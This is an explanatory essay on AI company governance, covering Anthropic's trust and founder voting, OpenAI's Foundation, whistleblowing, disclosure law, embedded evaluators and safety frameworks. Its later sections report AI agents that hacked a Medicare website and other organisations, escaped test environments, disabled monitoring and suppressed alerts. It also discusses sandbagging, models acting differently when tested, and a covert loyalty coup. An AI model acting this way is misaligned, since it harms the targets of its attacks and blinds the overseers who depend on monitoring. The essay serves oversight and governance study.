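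If the trust's three directors and the seventh director oppose the release and the founders' three directors support it, the board can stop it by four votes to three. It could also dismiss the chief executive by the same margin. The founders could replace their own three directors, but they would still have only three votes, and they couldn't remove the seventh director on their own.

If the seventh director supports the release, it goes ahead by four votes to three. The trust would then want to remove that director, but the nominating committee could refuse. Replacing the three who voted against the release would make no difference, since they already agree with the trust. Gadinis warns of this situation in the Boston 25 News story, saying that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

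An empty seventh seat would also favour the founders. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Even without such a rule, a motion to stop the release would fail if the vote were tied three to three, and executives who already had authority to release the model could go ahead. The founders' committee could keep the seat empty by rejecting each person the trust proposed.

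The trust therefore can't stop a release unless the seventh director, or one the founders elected, agrees with its three directors. Those three could still make a release embarrassing, because their public resignations over a pathogen risk would alarm customers, employees and governments regardless of the vote.

The founders could also put pressure on the board after losing a vote. If a four-to-three majority dismissed Dario Amodei, the other founders might leave with him, and many researchers might follow. Israel's assurance that OpenAI's crisis couldn't happen at Anthropic is too strong if it means the board couldn't face the same threat. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier critique on LessWrong, also concludes from OpenAI's case that real power in an AI company may not match its governing documents.

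### The trust and the founders against public shareholders

Suppose the trust and the founders agree to delay the model for three months, and every outside shareholder objects. The outsiders can't elect any directors. The trust chooses three, and the trust and the founders' committee jointly choose the seventh. The founders decide the vote on the remaining three if they vote all their shares together, because the outsiders have only about 39% of the general votes.

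A hostile bidder could buy every share that outsiders own and still have no one on the board. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports the prospectus's warnings that the structure could make unwanted mergers and the removal of directors harder, and that the trust's and founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders. Shareholders can sue, but courts will rarely overturn a public benefit corporation's careful decision.

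Shareholders can also sell their shares. If that lowered the share price, it would reduce the founders' wealth and the value of employees' pay, and make new capital more expensive. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, each founder's stake would have been worth about $21 billion. The founders would therefore have a reason to listen to other shareholders, even though they could outvote them.

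Outsiders could gain votes in one case. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders back one candidate, three back another, and one abstains. If the first candidate gets 60% of the Class A votes, she also gets 60% of the Class F votes and wins. But this would give outsiders influence over at most three of the seven seats.

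### When the founders leave

The founders' share has no expiry date, but it can end if too few founders remain. According to Libnanews's description of the final prospectus, a 450-day period begins if Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. After that period, the company takes back the share without paying for it. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

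The two periods add up to about 18 months. If the Class F share keeps its votes during that time, two founders, or possibly one, could direct half of the general vote. This might matter a great deal if the founders left because they quarreled over safety.

Afterwards, the trust keeps its power to appoint directors, and holders of Class A shares elect the others. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, so that shareholders can replace only about a third of it each year. If each group included one of the shareholders' three seats, a hostile majority of shareholders would need three annual meetings to fill all three, and would still have chosen only three of the seven directors.

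Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He doubts that it is well suited to the work and describes it as a body for good governance, not AI safety. The four trustees' careers partly support this view, though trustees can hire advisers, and a former central banker may be better than a machine learning researcher at refusing powerful people.

The trust's share might also disappear or come under the control of someone who doesn't care about the mission. If that happened, Anthropic's rules would still require directors to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose, according to the Reuters report on KSL. But there would no longer be an independent body that could replace directors who neglected this duty.

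### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a narrow majority at Alphabet through the same kind of shares, but neither has a majority alone. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, sold shares to the public in 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts that offering, which concentrated power in Elon Musk, with Anthropic's, which spreads power among several executives.

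None of these three companies has a separate trust that elects most of its directors. Zuckerberg could replace Meta's entire board. Anthropic's founders can replace only three directors, so they have less formal power over their board than he does. But their votes are more durable in one respect, because founders elsewhere usually lose votes as they sell or donate their shares. Lichtenberg calculates that an Anthropic founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote.

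Companies can get around this limit by issuing shares without votes. In October 2026, Meta announced that it would give shareholders one non-voting share for each share they owned. A founder with 100 shares would then have 200, worth about as much in total as the original 100, and could sell the new ones without losing a vote. Google issued similar shares in 2014. A Meta shareholder has challenged the plan in Delaware's Court of Chancery. The founders of Cloudflare, an internet company, are in the same court because they tried to add founder control seven years after their listing. Legal 500 expects Zuckerberg to do better than they will, because he already had his majority under Meta's charter.

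### The case for insulation from investors

Investors share in a company's profits but bear only a small part of the harm its products might do. If they can replace the board, they can press it to accept risks that are good for them but bad for the world, whereas directors they can't remove are free to refuse. Anthropic says it created its trust to help the company balance its goals responsibly, and the trustees gain nothing from a higher share price.

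Investors do not seem to demand much compensation for giving up control. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to insist on control, so these figures don't prove that founder control improves companies. They also measure shareholder returns, not safety.

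Protecting a company's leaders from investors is useful only if the leaders are more careful than the investors. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times. Shareholders who wanted more caution had tried for years to raise such issues at its annual meetings, but Meta resisted, and Zuckerberg's votes protected it from them. The investors who asked Alphabet for a committee on risks to society failed partly for the same reason.

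### Unaccountable guardians and the Ben and Jerry's risk

Critics of these structures ask who gave the people protecting the mission their authority. Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but the founders lead the company that made this judgement. They also helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in the selection could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

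Public shareholders may not be a better source of authority, since they are richer than most people and don't represent the poor or the unborn. A stronger form of the criticism is that someone should be able to remove trustees who turn out to be foolish or corrupt. The trustees choose their own successors, and normally only the founders can take away the trustees' 50.1%.

The opposite danger is that guardians who do their job may wreck the company. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. Unilever couldn't simply dismiss this board, which still depended on Unilever to run the business. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company so that sales could continue, and the independent board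 sued.

Fortune (2026) reports on a paper that describes a similar "Ben and Jerry's risk" at AI companies. The paper, published that May on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, warns that a clash between a mission's guardian and the investors could ruin both. If the OpenAI Foundation blocked OpenAI's main product for a year, for example, investors might refuse to provide more money and researchers might leave. The Foundation would then lose most of its wealth, along with its influence over how anyone builds AI.

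The paper considers Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. This would let investors escape a ruinous deadlock, but it would also tempt them to remove the trust whenever it became expensive. A high threshold reduces that temptation but doesn't eliminate it, since nearly all investors might unite against the trust if a decision halved the value of their shares.

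Anthropic's listing weakens the comparison. The paper came out before the company created its founders' share. If the old failsafe survived and the Class F votes count towards it, no supermajority is possible without the founders, so outside investors can no longer use the failsafe on their own. If Mowshowitz is right about the employees, people who work at Anthropic now hold most of the power to end a deadlock.

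OpenAI's investors have no comparable way to remove the Foundation, but it may still lose its powers in a negotiation when the company needs money. Fortune reports a fear that OpenAI would ask the attorneys general to loosen their 2025 agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price.

### A few people in control of very powerful AI

If a company built AI capable of transforming the economy or overthrowing a government, the rules for electing its board would also affect who held that power.

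| Company | Who can choose most of the board | Whose agreement is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | His alone |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | His alone |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Both founders' |
| Anthropic | The trust, with the nominating committee's consent | The trustees' and the committee's |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | That of a majority of its directors |

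Under single-founder control, a company's conduct depends on one person's character and on whoever inherits the shares. A group is safer if its members judge independently. Suppose each of seven founders has a 10% chance of supporting an abuse of power. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least four support it is about 0.3%, compared with 10% for a single founder. But Anthropic's founders have worked together for years, and two of them are siblings, so their choices may not be independent. If all seven always agreed, the chance would be 10% again.

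Anthropic's trust adds people from outside this circle, which should make a joint mistake less likely. The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power than the trust, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation has since gained a second director who is not also a director of the company. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's trust, in September 2026. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

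The number of people needed to approve a dangerous action matters more than the number needed to elect a board. At Anthropic, four directors have to agree before the board can stop a release that the executives want. At OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee can stop a release without the agreement of the company's board. Letting each of several groups stop a release on its own would protect better against an irreversible mistake than requiring them to agree first. A timid or spiteful group could then delay a harmless model, but the company could still release it later.

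Votes offer little protection against a chief executive who secretly changes whom a model obeys, as in an AI-enabled coup. The executive would not need to own a share or win an election to do this, and directors with the right to dismiss the executive could use it only if they found out in time.

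## Who knows what inside and outside the company

A sign that an AI system is dangerous usually appears first in a log or a test result. That information then has to pass from an engineer to an executive, from the executive to the board, from the company to a regulator, and from the regulator to the public. At each step, someone may have a reason to withhold it.

### The Medicare case

In June 2026, OpenAI had an AI agent research medical spending in Australia as part of an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from one government institute, then hacked into a website for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. The site held no private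 or financial data about individuals.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Date in Australia | Who learned of the breach | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | Nobody (OpenAI emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare) | At least 29 |
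| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff | 1 |
| 17 September | Advisers to the responsible minister | 6 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 2 |

The longest delay came before anyone at OpenAI knew about the breach. The breach was one event among billions of agent runs, and no engineer hid it. OpenAI found it only because it searched its old records after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

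OpenAI then kept the information to itself for about four weeks, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking was reasonable, since a false report would have wasted the agency's time, but the website stayed open to the same attack throughout. The delay also postponed a scandal, though there is no evidence that OpenAI intended this. The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

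Governments can also have reasons to control the news. Before the prime minister's office knew, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both sides agreed.

This was a near-term case, and the harm was small. Officials would probably have handled a more alarming discovery faster after August, because they would not have marked it "low impact", as they did this one. But it would have taken just as long for someone to look at the logs.

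### From the engineer to the executives

Many banks and insurers divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". Schuett applied the model to AI developers in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI*. The first line consists of the people who build and run the systems, and their managers. The second consists of specialists in risk, security and compliance, who advise the first line and check its work. The third is internal audit, which is independent of management and tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

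Suppose an engineer notices that a model behaves better when it seems to detect a test. She tells her manager, who should tell the risk team, but his bonus depends on the launch date. The risk team should tell the chief executive, who wants to release the model before a rival does. If the warning goes no further than the manager or the chief executive, the company releases the model, and the engineer may assume that someone senior has accepted the risk.

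An internal auditor could pick 20 of last year's warnings at random and trace what happened to each, without having to judge the model herself. If five had disappeared, she would report this to the directors whether or not the chief executive wanted her to.

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Schuett argues that internal auditors would find weak risk practices, give the board a more accurate picture and offer whistleblowers someone to approach. He also notes that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors are able to notice what is wrong. Many large banks had all three lines before the 2008 financial crisis, so the model is not sufficient.

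At AI developers, the AI system itself may also interfere with warnings. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An auditor who sampled only the warnings that reached a person would miss these cases.

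### From the executives to the board

Delaware law gives directors a duty to monitor, which lawyers call the Caremark duty. Caremark was a healthcare company that paid about $250 million to settle claims over improper payments to doctors. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In 1996 the Court of Chancery approved a modest settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them.

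Under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a shareholder who sues directors for failed oversight has to show that they utterly failed to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously failed to oversee it. Either failure counts as disloyalty, so a charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages for it, though it can for carelessness.

Shareholders usually lose these cases early, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people. According to the shareholder who sued, managers had received several reports of contamination, but the board's minutes showed no discussion of them. The board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. Strine, as chief justice, wrote that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only food, and that the board had to make a good-faith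 effort to monitor it. The company's compliance with ordinary food regulations was not enough. The court let the case continue without finding the directors liable.

By the same reasoning, the directors of an AI developer would risk liability if they had no system for hearing about dangerous models. If they received a short safety report every quarter and believed it, they would probably avoid liability, even if the report was poor.

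The duty also mainly concerns whether the company obeys the law. In a 2009 case about Citigroup, the Court of Chancery refused to hold directors liable for missing signs of the coming mortgage crisis, because the losses came from business risk. A danger that involves no lawbreaking may likewise fall outside the duty. But California now requires large AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks (explained below). If executives ignore the framework, the company breaks the law, so its board probably has to monitor whether they follow it.

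Executives have a matching duty. In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the same court held that officers must report serious warning signs in their own area to those above them. An executive who hides a test result could therefore be personally liable, but only if a shareholder finds out.

### Ethics boards

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that most directors work part-time and depend on management for information. They suggest that an ethics board could be an additional independent source. It could review releases, commission outside tests, examine the company's risk practices or take reports from whistleblowers. This work would help most if the ethics board could speak directly to the directors and they were willing to act.

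An ethics board is usually weaker than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Google shut down one external council a week after announcing it, amid objections to some members. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for three years. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the 11 board members resigned. Axon then paused the project. Resigning publicly gave the members more influence than advising had, though they could do it only once.

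An ethics board can also make a company less careful. Schuett and colleagues warn that if other teams rely on the board's review, they may assess risks less thoroughly themselves. This would be dangerous if the board had time for only a quick check.

### Employees who speak out

If each of the four handovers has an 80% chance of succeeding, a warning has about a 41% chance of reaching the public. A second, independent channel with the same chance of success would raise this to about 65%. Whistleblowers can provide such a channel because they can bypass the managers who have a reason to stop the warning.

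For several years, employees leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which might be worth millions of dollars. Lider's *Glavni ljudi napuštaju Altmanov Open AI zbog zabrinutosti za sigurnost* reports that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it. After the news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause on shares. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's earned shares. It released former employees from the agreement unless the promise not to criticise was mutual, according to Al-Wafd's *OpenAI تلغي اتفاقية مثيرة للجدل مع الموظفين*.

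The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on the "right to warn". Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, lists its four requests. Companies should

- drop agreements that forbid criticism;
- create an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators;
- support open criticism that does not reveal trade secrets;
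- not punish employees who go public after the official channels fail.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, made part of this mandatory. A developer may not punish an employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or forbid such reports by contract. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and tell their officers and directors about the reports every quarter. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

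However, these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw the problem may have to rely on California's general law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also protects only reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not mention journalists or outside researchers.

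This limit could have mattered in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, without giving him details or anything in writing (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing its secrets.

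OpenAI replied that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to misconduct beyond what the researchers had described but does not specify it. Outsiders can't tell who is right. If Korbak's account is accurate, SB 53 might protect the concerns he raised inside OpenAI about monitoring, but probably not his conversations with METR. The three also warned that their dismissal was frightening their former colleagues (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds, because employees don't know what those grounds were.

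The US Sarbanes–Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud on shareholders. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act.

The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras (2025, in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*) argues that protecting whistleblowers is not enough. AI workers learn about problems long before regulators can, she says, so they should have power as well as a right to complain. She proposes a second chamber beside the board, elected by workers, which could veto major decisions and would help choose top management. This would give people who understand the models a much more direct role in decisions. But in 2023 most of OpenAI's employees campaigned for the return of a chief executive whom the board had accused of withholding information from it, so an elected chamber might have sided with him too.

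### What developers must tell governments

| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the strictest duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
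| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most capable models | Publish safety plans; report safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk" (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | Document the model; for systemic risk, also test the model, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents without undue delay | 2 August 2025; the Commission can fine providers from 2 August 2026 |

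Large developers must also regularly send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which the public may never see.

The Medicare breach would probably not have been reportable under SB 53. Most of the critical safety incidents that the statute defines involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare agent injured nobody, and the published accounts don't describe it as deceiving OpenAI. Even for an incident that qualifies, the 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers it, so no deadline applies to an incident that a company misses because it doesn't read its logs.

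Regulators can also ask companies for information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and subpoenaed the company. According to his office, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but did not answer detailed questions about the incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages.

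Bonta sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). OpenAI says it has been open about these incidents and that the state is singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has. No court has ruled on the claims. The state wants up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant (International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026)). If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe up to $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. An order to change its practices or give up profits could cost it far more.

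### What investors learn

A company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus, and investors can sue if it contains a materially false or misleading statement. They therefore have more reason to believe a prospectus than a blog post. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 includes a section on the risks of its governance structure. The cover carries the standard warning that no regulator has vouched for the document's accuracy.

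But securities law protects investors, and the facts that matter to them can differ from those that matter to everyone else. Losing a large customer might worry them more than a small chance of human extinction. Lawyers also tend to list every danger they can think of, so that nobody can later claim they weren't warned. This makes it hard for a reader to tell remote dangers from those that currently worry the company's engineers.

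### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could report what they found without waiting for each level of management to pass it on.

The companies and evaluators then disagreed about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that, as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

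On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and access to its internal systems. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction was unjustified. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports during the previous year, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

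Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but it needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also chose and pays Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, which already had a business partnership with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators objects to such arrangements in principle, because an evaluator might soften its findings to protect the rest of its business.

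OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

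Apollo's team of six has four months, so its work will probably last until at least March 2027. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but Zvi Mowshowitz, a more sympathetic observer, reached a similar conclusion in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He praised the choice of evaluators but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

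These arrangements still allow much more thorough work than the Hugging Face investigation did. Its three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis. One of the researchers said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't dismiss its examiners. Both AI companies chose their own evaluators, and each had promised outside assessments only in a voluntary White House accord.

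### Harms that have not happened yet

A past harm is easier to report than a future one. The Medicare breach had a date, a victim and a record of what the agent did. A safety researcher who fears that next year's model will hide its intentions may have only one odd test result as evidence, and colleagues may interpret it differently.

Tests don't settle such disputes well. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn anything from tests beyond the specific settings tested. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel said that evaluations become less accurate as the systems become more complex.

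False alarms make this worse. Suppose a company's staff notice 1,000 odd results in a year, and one is a sign of real catastrophic danger. They have a 90% chance of reporting the dangerous one and a 5% chance of reporting each harmless one. On average, executives will receive about 50 false alarms and 0.9 real warnings, so any given report has less than a 2% chance of being real. An executive who has investigated 40 reports and found nothing may reasonably stop giving new ones priority, even though ignoring a real one could kill everyone.

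A company can make such warnings easier to pass on by agreeing in advance which events must be reported. Under a rule such as "Tell the board if a model disables monitoring in any test", a nervous employee only has to show that the event happened, not that the model is dangerous. Such a rule still won't cover dangers that nobody thought of when writing it.

### The costs of openness

Publishing a warning can help the wrong people. If OpenAI had described the flaw in the Medicare website before Services Australia took the site offline, other hackers could have exploited it. A detailed account of how a model helped make a pathogen could do more harm. Details of a training method might help a less careful rival catch up, which could harm the far future as well as the company's profits.

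These drawbacks depend on who receives the information and when. In 2025, OpenAI gave CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, early access to its ChatGPT Agent. The centre's experts found two new security flaws and combined them with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents this kind of testing as a way to find and fix such flaws. OpenAI got the security benefit of outside scrutiny without first revealing the attack method to hackers.

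The same approach would work for many warnings. An attacker or a rival can do little with the date of an incident, its severity or the number of similar ones, so a company could usually publish these soon after warning the victims. It could share the technical details privately with a regulator or an embedded evaluator. In the Medicare case, calling the Australian government in August would have revealed almost no secrets and might have closed the hole a month earlier.

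Information is hardest to handle when it is both commercially valuable and necessary for judging the danger, such as how a company trained a model to obey its monitors. The company then has a legitimate reason to keep it secret, which it could also use as an excuse to hide a failure. Apollo's agreement deals with this by forbidding redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable, and by letting Apollo explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Readers would then know how much of the argument depended on the redacted information.

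Openness can also expose a company to lawsuits. OpenAI searched its records, disclosed incidents, and is now defending a lawsuit that uses those incidents as evidence. Another company might decide not to search. American aviation has reduced this problem since the 1970s by letting pilots report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence for it. A similar rule for AI could protect companies that promptly report an accident, while those that conceal one would still face the full penalty.

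## Decisions on training, release and pausing

Once a warning reaches the people who run an AI company, they have to decide whether to keep training the model, release it or stop. Several large developers have settled some of these decisions in advance by publishing safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a developer must have before it continues training a model or releases it.

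### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical threats, hacking, and AI that improves AI. A new OpenAI model that might help people make a pathogen would fall under the first.

The framework sets two thresholds for biological capability. A model reaches "High" if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could create a biological threat without human help when connected to laboratory equipment.

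OpenAI then *evaluates* the model, perhaps by comparing how well novices plan the work with and without it. Evaluations can miss rare behaviour. When Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs in July 2026, it found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If each hack took one run, someone who checked 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 98% chance of missing all three. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Under OpenAI's framework, if staff can't design a test that gets around this, they should assume a cautiously high estimate of the model's real ability.

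The result determines which safeguards OpenAI needs. A High model needs strong security while OpenAI develops it, and protection against misuse before release. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, then recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

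As an exception, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. One condition, according to AiNews, is that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the industry norm. If this were the only condition and rivals blocked 50% of attempts at misuse, OpenAI could go from blocking 95% to blocking 51%.

The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition does not distinguish between a pandemic that kills 5,000 people and one that kills everyone. It might also exclude a bloodless coup, and none of the framework's three areas directly covers a chief executive who secretly trains a model to be loyal to him.

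OpenAI had to apply its strictest rule in 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for hacking. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began a limited release. The release could still have complied with the framework, because the rule requires a halt only until OpenAI specifies good enough safeguards. But OpenAI wrote that standard, judged whether it had met it, and was free to change it.

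### Who has the last word

OpenAI's leadership decides on releases, but the Foundation's safety committee can halt them. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on its legal duties and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own decisions.

Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, resembled OpenAI's. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, explains that the policy matched each level of capability with a set of protections. Anthropic also promised to pause if it couldn't provide those protections in time, a pledge it dropped in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, centres on regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. Versions from 2024 and 2025 gave the final decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", who then informed the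 board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The chief executive still seems to make the final decision in practice, unless a majority of directors overrules him.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework leave the decision to governance bodies inside Google. One is an AGI safety council led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Alphabet's board could overrule these bodies, but Larry Page and Sergey Brin can together choose that board.

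OpenAI therefore seems to be the only one of the three with a standing committee outside management that can block a release by itself.

### Starting or stopping a training run

Developers train a frontier model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge collection of text, which gives it general knowledge and skills. Reinforcement learning then makes it much better at acting on its own.

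The decision to start a training run most directly affects the risk of losing control of a model. People can't lose control of a model that doesn't exist, and a company that holds off can always start later. Pausing halfway offers less protection because the partly trained model is still on the company's computers. The pause may also come too late, since a model can do harm during training.

OpenAI accepted part of this reasoning after its agents escaped their test environments. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, which are detailed arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them.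 OpenAI called this standard aspirational for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

Safety cases are hard to write for AI models because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do at the end of its training, whereas an engineer writing one for a reactor knows what the finished reactor will do. The company may need to pause training several times to test the model and rewrite the case, which takes time. IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, reported that by November OpenAI had acknowledged that safety cases slowed its releases.

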